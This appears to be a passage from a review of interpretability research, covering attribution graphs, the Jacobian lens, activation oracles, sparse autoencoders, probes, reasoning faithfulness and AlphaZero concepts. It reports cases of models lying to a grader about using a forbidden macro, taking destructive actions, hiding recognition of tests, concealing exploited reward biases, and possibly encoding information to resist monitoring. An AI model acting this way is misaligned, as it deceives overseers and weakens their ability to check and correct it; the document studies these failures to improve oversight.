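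A model's explanation of how it works may not match how it actually works. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. In the graph, however, one path estimates that the answer is about 92, while another determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. The explanation can differ from the method because the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately.

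Ameisen and colleagues tested the last-digit path by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 plus 6. They concluded that exact figures from such tests should be treated with caution.

Lindsey and colleagues found that their tracing graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Interpretability researchers had picked the prompts, which were often short, so the figure may be lower for the long documents and coding tasks that people give models every day. Even the successful graphs cover only a small part of what the model computes.

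### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons, turns a list of activations into a ranking of the words that those activations tend to make the model output, immediately or later. It doesn't require a dictionary of features. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the lens and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

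To build the lens, researchers calculate how a tiny change in each activation at one layer would alter the final layer, at the same token and at every later one. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average it over many tokens and a thousand texts to get a single table, J. For a list of activations h, and leaving out some rescaling, the lens computes

word scores = U × J × h

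where U is the model's own table for converting its final layer into a score for each word. Suppose that raising one activation by 0.01 raises the score of "spider" by 0.03 in one text and by 0.01 in another. The rates are 3 and 1, so the average is 2. Averaging matters because a rate from a single text would mix the general tendency to say "spider" with whatever was going on in that text.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

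The lens can also show the order of steps in a calculation. When Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the value 21 reaches the top of the ranking first, then 42 a few layers later, and finally the answer, 49.

Directions tied to words account for at most 10% of the variation in a model's activations at any layer, but they seem to matter a great deal for reasoning. The researchers built probes for unstated middle steps by comparing average activations, then split each probe into a part made of these word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder while holding the word directions fixed, the rate fell from 28% to 6%.

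A second experiment shows that finding a concept in a model doesn't reveal what the model uses it for. As the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on it.

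An overseer also can't treat a word's absence from the lens as proof that the model isn't using the information. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, yet no number appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked the model how long a line was. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that the model can express in a single token.

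### Descriptions in plain language

A list of words takes a lot of interpretation. "Spider" could mean that the model has identified the animal in a riddle or that it has detected a possible bug in some code. Two newer methods use a language model to describe activations in sentences.

An activation oracle lets a researcher ask questions about another model's activations. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Researchers insert the activations at reserved places in the oracle's prompt, next to an ordinary question in English, and the oracle writes an answer (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026). *Activation Oracles* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, describes a case in which the oracle revealed both the goal of a suspect model and a secret word.

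According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle is usually trained on conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the words that came before or after the activations. The prediction task makes results harder to interpret, because an oracle may reconstruct the original text and answer from that. A correct answer about a model's goal is less impressive if someone could have guessed it from the prompt.

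The wording of the question matters too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to ask whether a model took its situation to be a test or real use. The researchers read activations at three depths and presented the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that simple rewording moved their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

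Their main method, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations without needing a question about them. It consists of two more copies of the model. The first receives a list of activations and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for keeping the squared error between the original and rebuilt activations small. The reasoning is that if the activations can be recovered from a description, it must contain much of the same information.

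Before this training starts, both copies practise on summaries of the text that produced the activations. After this practice, the rebuilt activations account for 30–40% of the variance, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average and 100% is a perfect copy. By the end of training, they account for 60–80%.

The reward doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. Some early runs without the summaries did produce garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The second copy could still rebuild the activations almost as well from the altered versions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

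They then returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model. The edit worked about half the time, with the second line usually ending in "mouse" or "house". So the description reflected something that affected the rhyme, although some of the new lines were odd.

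The descriptions often contain false details. One named a particular Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records but never mentioned that work. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no similar way to check claims about what the model was representing, so they use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses and test them with other methods.

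### Interpretability in the 2026 system cards

Developers often release a model with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safety testing. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount two investigations from before that release. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in their original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is unusually good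 confirmation because the examples are evidence independent of the activation readings.

In the other case, testers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An attribution graph showed features for "ends in 91" while the model was still reading the question, so it had worked out the answer before using the tool. It then relied more on its own result than on the tool's. The natural-language descriptions mentioned deception only at the wrongly reported result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this timing as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone.

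The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026, found something more worrying. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are short commands that stand for longer ones. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. Its written output didn't mention a grader, but the descriptions of its activations did, and they presented the false line as a way to mislead the grader. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, also reports that pushing the model along directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while pushing it along directions for negative emotions made them rarer.

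In June, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. If so, teaching the model which actions are off limits won't do much to prevent them.

Developers have also used these methods to check whether models recognise safety tests. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test gives its developers false reassurance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that removing directions for concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that a model hadn't shown before.

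Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested, using 16 sets of tests. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript as recognised if any description referred to a test. By this measure, the model recognised more than 5% of the transcripts as tests in 10 of the 16 sets. In 7 of those 10, it never mentioned a test in its output. The same method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work, both conversations about designing tests.

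As expected, the measure also rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards those of a model told it was being tested, and generally fell when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. But it is useful only for comparisons. A score of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test, and looking at 100 tokens instead of 50 could only have raised the score.

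By November the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 included a score for links between a model's recognition that it is being tested and its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator examines each audit transcript with interpretability tools and a judge rates it from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings connect this recognition to a definite choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

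cheema's complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. The 43% could consist mostly of harmless choices, or of cases where the model would have done something dangerous outside a test. Running the same transcripts with the recognition suppressed, and reporting the difference, would help to tell these apart.

### A complete account or a useful tool?

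Researchers disagree about what this work should aim for. The ambitious goal is a complete account of how a model works, detailed enough to trace any output back through every step. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they wanted to reverse engineer language models. Leo Gao of OpenAI has defended this goal, and he led the work on weight-sparse models, which are an attempt to make it achievable.

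On the pragmatic view, researchers should choose a defined problem, such as finding out why a model answers in Russian, and use whatever methods help most. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved in this direction in late 2025, and Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its priorities the same way in 2026. Barez and colleagues list both views among six orientations in the field, which also include studying how models develop during training and using AI to automate the research.

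The main argument for the pragmatic view is that researchers can tell whether they are making progress, because it is much easier to score whether they solved a problem than how well they understand a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a problem with a known answer. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score models during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it did so.

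An AI agent had to find the cause of this model's odd behaviour. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do so without seeing the training data. Typically an agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions of the activations that referred to known biases in scoring systems. The autoencoder's training text didn't include the documents about the invented study, so it hadn't simply learned to repeat them. But it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it inherited whatever that model had learned from them.

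The ambitious view also has a strong argument, because an overseer needs to know what a model *isn't* doing. However many hidden motives a tool has found, it may have missed another, and someone with a complete account of the model could check whether it had.

The same experiment shows how easily a tool can miss a concept by reading the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activations just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for biases in scoring systems. The outputs of autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model often included particular biases, but never the general idea that connected them. An overseer investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

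## How far can explanations of a model be trusted?

An explanation of a model can be easy to understand and still be wrong. A researcher who labels a feature "Texas" has chosen the tool, the layer and the label, and the model may have reached its answer in another way. Barez and colleagues set out standards for testing such explanations. An explanation is *faithful* if the parts it describes cause the behaviour to the degree stated. It is *complete* if those parts account for all of the behaviour. It is *robust*, or stable, if it stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the prompt or retraining the interpretability tool. Barez and colleagues also ask whether people who have the explanation predict the model's behaviour better than people who don't.

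### Switching parts off

A common way to test a proposed circuit is to switch it off, by replacing its activations with reference values, and then to restore it and switch off everything else. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly. Without the circuit it scores 20%, and with only the circuit it scores 60%. Barez and colleagues define two measures:

necessity = 1 − (score without the circuit / original score) = 1 − 20/80 = 0.75

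sufficiency = score with only the circuit / original score = 60/80 = 0.75

Necessity and sufficiency agree here, but they can differ sharply. If a model has two circuits that can each perform a task alone, switching one off changes nothing, so its necessity is 0 while its sufficiency is 1. A safety team could remove a circuit for deception and declare the problem solved while a backup circuit still produced the same behavior.

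Switching off all the supposedly irrelevant parts together can also hide a mistake in an explanation. Suppose one of them adds 5 to the score of the word "yes" and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone shifts the score by 5. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. Its method divides a model's weights into simple pieces, and the pieces it counts as unused for an input must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly. The method searches for the combination that does the most damage instead of trying combinations at random. The researchers used the resulting pieces to edit by hand how a model predicts emotions. That model had only 67 million weights, so the method is still a long way from being applied to commercial chatbots.

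Researchers can explain even a small network in several ways. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things such as the different ways of shuffling a pack of cards. In 2023 researchers published an explanation of the method these networks had learned. A 2024 paper argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A 2025 paper found both incomplete and offered a broader explanation that covered them.

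### Would a second attempt find the same features?

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If training simply uncovered features already in the model, the seed shouldn't matter much.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize the average overlap between partners. Overlap is 1 if two features point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if it overlapped with its partner by at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. With 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model, only 30% were shared. With about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia,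 about 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features looked sensible. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation predicted well when it would fire. A researcher who had trained only the other autoencoder would not have found this feature.

A larger experiment suggests the problem is milder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none. Removing unstable features affected the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for how rarely the unstable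 features fire. Explanations of the unstable features were also more likely to mention fragments of words.

Taken together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The region therefore seems to be real, while the choice of individual features within it is partly arbitrary. Similarly, two surveyors could both map a field correctly even if one measured north and east and the other north-east and north-west. This is somewhat reassuring for a researcher who wants to know what a layer contains, but less so for an overseer, because a dangerous concept that rarely comes up would also have little effect on average predictions.

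Features can also be too broad or too narrow. Barez and colleagues describe *splitting*, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one feature with several. A feature for "bank" might helpfully split into one for investment banks and another for river banks, or less usefully into features that just respond to the word "bank" in any context. In *absorption*, a more specific feature activates in place of a general one. A feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because that word has its own feature. A monitor that relies on a general feature for deception could miss one kind of deception in the same way.

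Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't check the features an autoencoder finds against them. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead generated artificial activations from 3,200 invented features, with about 20 present at a time. Some features were far more common than others, as in real models. Four leading types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a similar gap in a small network built so that its true features were known. The autoencoder's directions overlapped with the true ones by only 0.37 to 0.47 on average, although transcoders did better in every configuration.

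Korznikov and colleagues then used real models to compare normal autoencoders with versions whose arrows or firing patterns were largely random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how easy their features were to explain, and the normal ones scored 0.90. On a test of targeted edits, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. However, one of the partly random versions was less random than it seems, because it let each arrow turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction. Two random arrows in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02, but a turn of that size is enough to give an arrow an overlap of 0.6 with almost any direction that training favours. The result is better evidence against the standard tests, which don't separate good features from mediocre ones, than against autoencoders in general.

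### What the reconstruction leaves out

To find out how much an autoencoder misses, researchers can replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model carry on. They often report the result as a percentage:

loss recovered = (error with activations set to zero − error with reconstruction) / (error with activations set to zero − original error)

Suppose a model's prediction error is normally 2, rises to 12 when the activations are set to zero, and is 2.18 when they are replaced with the reconstruction. The reconstruction avoids 9.82 of the 10 points of added error, so the loss recovered is 98.2%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports the same percentage for an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing.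 The percentage is high because setting the activations to zero increases the error so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

The increase in prediction error varies a lot between models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured it in nine open models. In Gemma-2-9B, the error rose by 0.080 from 2.884, which means the model typically gave the correct next token about 8% less probability than before. In Pythia-6.9B, the error rose by 0.238, which means about 21% less probability.

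A close reconstruction of a layer's output can also include a lot that the model doesn't use. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built replacement models from a layer's most active neurons plus a simple trained correction. These reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than transcoders, but came closer to the original model's predictions. So some of what a transcoder captures doesn't affect what the model does.

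They also found that the transcoder features most likely to reappear when training is repeated with a different random seed often correspond to single neurons. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in a second run, and about 7,600 of those matched a neuron. This matters for attribution graphs, which are built using transcoders, because a node that matches no neuron may reflect the transcoder more than the model. But transcoders are better than neurons at picking out rare and specific patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For about three-quarters of them, they found a transcoder feature that fired on the phrase, but they almost never found a neuron that did.

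### Comparisons with plain probes

If an interpretability tool really finds the concepts a model uses, it should be able to do something that simpler methods can't. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on the practical task of detecting whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B had a harmful purpose.

The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful ones included a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The main test used 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training examples. The researchers expected a classifier based on a few autoencoder features to do well on this test because it would have less opportunity to learn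 accidental patterns in the training examples.

The opposite happened. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A plain probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on new ones. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new requests. Training probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations lowered their scores by 0.002 on familiar requests and 0.048 on new ones. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly for the new requests.

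The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because it had helped to clean up the data used to train the probes. The researchers had learned from one of its features that all the questions in an early version of the data were harmless, so a probe could have scored well by looking for question marks. They fixed this before training the probes. They also admitted that they were no longer sure even a perfect autoencoder should outperform the probes at this task.

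Other comparisons gave similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that autoencoder features did no better overall than standard classifiers across more than a hundred tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once it looked hard for a strong alternative. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which activation oracles, a newer tool, gave AI agents no clear advantage in investigating models. The natural language autoencoder did help agents find a planted motive, so the benefit may depend on the tool and the task.

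A probe for deception may not carry over as well as the plain probes did. Harmful requests appear in the prompt, and people can label thousands of them, but nobody has thousands of confirmed cases of a model deceiving its developers on its own initiative. Barez and colleagues point to a 2024 result in which researchers detected hidden misbehaviour from the activations of models with a planted trigger, like the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. Deception that arose without anyone planting it might look different in the activations. Barez and colleagues also warn that directions found with one dataset and then used to steer a model often work less well on related tasks.

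### When the explanation comes from the model

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to read than activations, and it would be the ideal explanation if it accurately described what led to the answer.

Researchers use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask a question once without a hint and once with a hint that favours a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), in one such experiment, three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. But the experiment used only hints about what the user believed.

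*Lie to Me* also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A single overall rate can therefore be misleading, because it depends on the mix of hints. R1 would have acknowledged about 48% of the hints if half were harmful, and about 11% if one in ten were. The low rate for helpful hints is a problem for oversight because a leaked answer key is a helpful hint.

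In another test, researchers cut the written reasoning short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after they break a crucial step, the written steps may not have produced it. But the model could also have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down, so the test isn't conclusive on its own. *Lie to Me* concludes from work of this kind that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning.

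Reasoning can also be accurate in everything it mentions and still leave out what the reader needs. *Lie to Me* uses the term *monitorability* for how well reasoning reveals what the reader needs, and reports that it varies sharply between model families. Anthropic's 2026 investigations found important omissions. Claude Mythos Preview wrote nothing about misleading a grader when it hid its use of a macro, and Claude Opus 4.6 often seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. So written reasoning can still reveal a problem, but an overseer can't conclude that there is no problem just because the reasoning doesn't mention one.

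A model's reports about its internal states are hard to trust for a different reason. The model can describe itself plausibly using only what people have written about minds and machines. Barez and colleagues discuss research that trains models to report on themselves. Much of it depends on whether a model has *privileged access*, meaning that it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence could not get. One check would be to have a second model predict the first one's behaviour from the same transcripts. If the second model did just as well, the first model's reports wouldn't show that it had privileged access.

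Two cases from Anthropic's research are reasons to be cautious about a model's explanations of itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match the method it used. In the experiment on lines of a fixed width, numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens only when researchers asked the model how long a line was. An accurate answer could therefore come from a new calculation prompted by the question, and reveal little about how the model had decided where to break the line.

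### When the fault is rare

A probe with a score of 0.999 can still rate many harmless requests above a harmful one. Suppose an overseer applies it to a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and it works as well on them as it did in Google DeepMind's test. On average, the probe will rate about 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 1,000, above any given harmful one.

The number of false alarms depends on how high a score the overseer requires before raising the alarm. Smith and colleagues don't give error rates, so assume a detector that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

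| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged requests, about 1%, are harmful. If the same detector were run on a test set that was half harmful, about 99% of its alarms would be correct. In real use, an overseer who automatically blocked every flagged request would be wrong about 99 times out of 100. The detector would still be useful, because it narrows a million requests to about 10,000 and misses only one harmful request.

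This calculation requires known error rates. Researchers can estimate them from labelled examples for harmful requests, but not for a hidden motive that nobody has seen before.

### The dispute over relying on interpretability

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that years of interpretability research have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave because the field rests on a flawed assumption. It contrasts Google DeepMind's retreat from autoencoders with the hope of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

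Their verdict on results now looks too harsh. The researchers who traced Claude's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training examples learned something true about the model and confirmed it with evidence from outside the model. The doubt about foundations is harder to dismiss. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input, and accept that a network without separate parts couldn't be taken apart at all. Even if the parts exist, a large model may use too many of them at each token for anyone to follow.

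By contrast, Neel Nanda, a co-author of both comparisons with plain probes, doubts that current lines of research will produce a highly reliable way to monitor a superintelligent system, whether they study its internals or only its behaviour (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025). The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, wrote that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead.

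One of Nanda's reasons is that proving a negative is so hard. Researchers can find evidence of a deceptive circuit, but if they find none, he asks how they would know they hadn't missed one. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that has examined 30% of a model's computation and found no circuit for deception, when the circuit is in the other 70%. They recommend that the team state exactly what it searched instead of reporting that no such circuit exists. The problem is worse when the team studies a replacement model, because a mechanism could be present in the original but absent from the replacement.

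Passing an audit is still some evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose 10 models in 100 have one and an audit finds half of them. Of the 95 models that pass, 5 have a hidden goal, so a pass lowers the risk from 10% to about 5%. This is useful but far from a guarantee, and in practice nobody knows what share of hidden goals an audit would find.

Nanda therefore recommends keeping interpretability as one layer among several defences. The layers help most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the overseer runs the 10,098 flagged requests through a second detector that has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently. It would flag about 98 of the 99 harmful requests and 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so about half of the remaining alarms would be correct, up from 1%. A second detector that made exactly the same mistakes as the first would flag all 10,098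 requests again.

Reading activations and watching behaviour often fail for different reasons. A model can behave well because it has recognised a test, and its activations may reveal this. But the two methods aren't fully independent. Barez and colleagues warn that a capable model might learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis, particularly if developers publish their methods. If a model recognises a test early enough, it may also never form a harmful plan, so both its behaviour and its activations would look innocent.

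## Can people learn what a superhuman game player knows?

An explanation of a language model is hard to check because nobody has a full list of what the model has learned. Checking is easier in board games. If someone claims to understand a program's idea, researchers can set up a new position and see whether that person finds the right move.

### Perfect play without reasons

Nothing about a chess endgame table is hidden, and a programmer can understand the whole procedure for building one in an afternoon. For a given set of pieces, the table lists the result of every possible position and how long a win takes. A computer builds it backwards, starting by marking every checkmate. Next it marks the positions from which a player can deliver one of those checkmates, and then the positions in which every legal move allows the opponent to do so. It keeps working back until it finds nothing new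 to mark, and the remaining positions are draws.

Complete tables now cover all of the more than 400 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, including kings and pawns. The longest forced win among them takes 549 moves if the players ignore the fifty-move rule, and some eight-piece endings take even longer. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through an earlier record, a 262-move win with a rook and knight against two knights. He wrote that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. A table lists how many moves a win takes after each option, so it can show that the alternatives to moving the king left on move 150 win more slowly or not at all, but it contains no other explanation for the move.

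People can learn some of the shorter endings. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook while a computer defended using a table of perfect play. The computer's defence was nothing like the textbook one, and Browne failed to win within 50 moves from a position that perfect play wins in 31. He studied the ending for about two weeks, tried again from a similar position, and won the bet by capturing the rook on the fiftieth move, still 19 moves slower than perfect play.

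### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

A neural network is far too small to store every chess position, so it has to learn something more general, which might overlap with what people know. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. A separate search uses these outputs to look ahead.

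In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained probes to read human concepts from AlphaZero's activations. The concepts included parts of the handwritten evaluation function in an old version of Stockfish, such as king safety, and 116 that the researchers wrote themselves. The probes could read many of them from the trained network, but much less accurately from an untrained one or from the raw board, so AlphaZero must have learned something related to them. Most became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's forecasts of the game's outcome from piece counts alone, and the resulting piece values settled close to those in beginners' books.

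Before seeing the paper's other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of its authors, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. In his view, the version from 32,000 training steps beat the one from 16,000 because it valued the pieces more accurately, while later versions were better at judging attacks and king safety. The researchers' measurements showed these skills developing in the same order. An expert could therefore describe in ordinary chess language how the network improved early in its training.

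This gets harder as the network gets stronger. As AlphaZero trained, Stockfish's score for threats first became easier to read from AlphaZero's activations, then harder. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without naming them in advance, and most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes for concepts such as control of the centre were up to 85% accurate in its early layers but only 50–65% accurate in deeper ones. These results don't prove that the deeper layers use ideas foreign to people, because a simple probe can miss a concept that the network stores in a more complicated form.

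AlphaZero also doesn't learn the same things every time it is trained. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and compared its replies to the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave about the same probability to a different reply. Many players today consider the two replies equally good. A student who learned from only one of these networks could easily conclude that its preferred reply was better, when the preference was an accident of training.

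### Thirteen concepts and four grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and to teach them to some of the world's best players.

They started from AlphaZero's search, which picks one line of play in each position and rejects others. They recorded the network's activations along the chosen line and along rejected ones, then looked for a weighted sum of activations that was higher on the chosen line at every step. Each set of weights they found is a candidate concept. Suppose two activations are 2 and 5 on the chosen line, and 2 and 3 on a rejected one. Weights of 0 and 1 give 5 for the chosen line and 3 for the other. The method favours weights that, like these, leave out activations that don't help. If a plan is meant to prevent something,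 the sum should be lower on the chosen line, so the researchers reversed the comparison.

Many candidates are useless to a grandmaster because they describe something familiar or apply to only one position. The researchers therefore focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version should score about 61% against the other under the Elo formula, so these positions involved things AlphaZero was still learning late in its training.

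The researchers then checked whether a machine could learn each concept. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the later version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

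To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining concept from activation patterns typical of AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns typical of human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages. The test measures what people know only indirectly, since a grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it in tournaments because it is too risky.

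According to the player's blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, the four grandmasters were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues published the scores without names:

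| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

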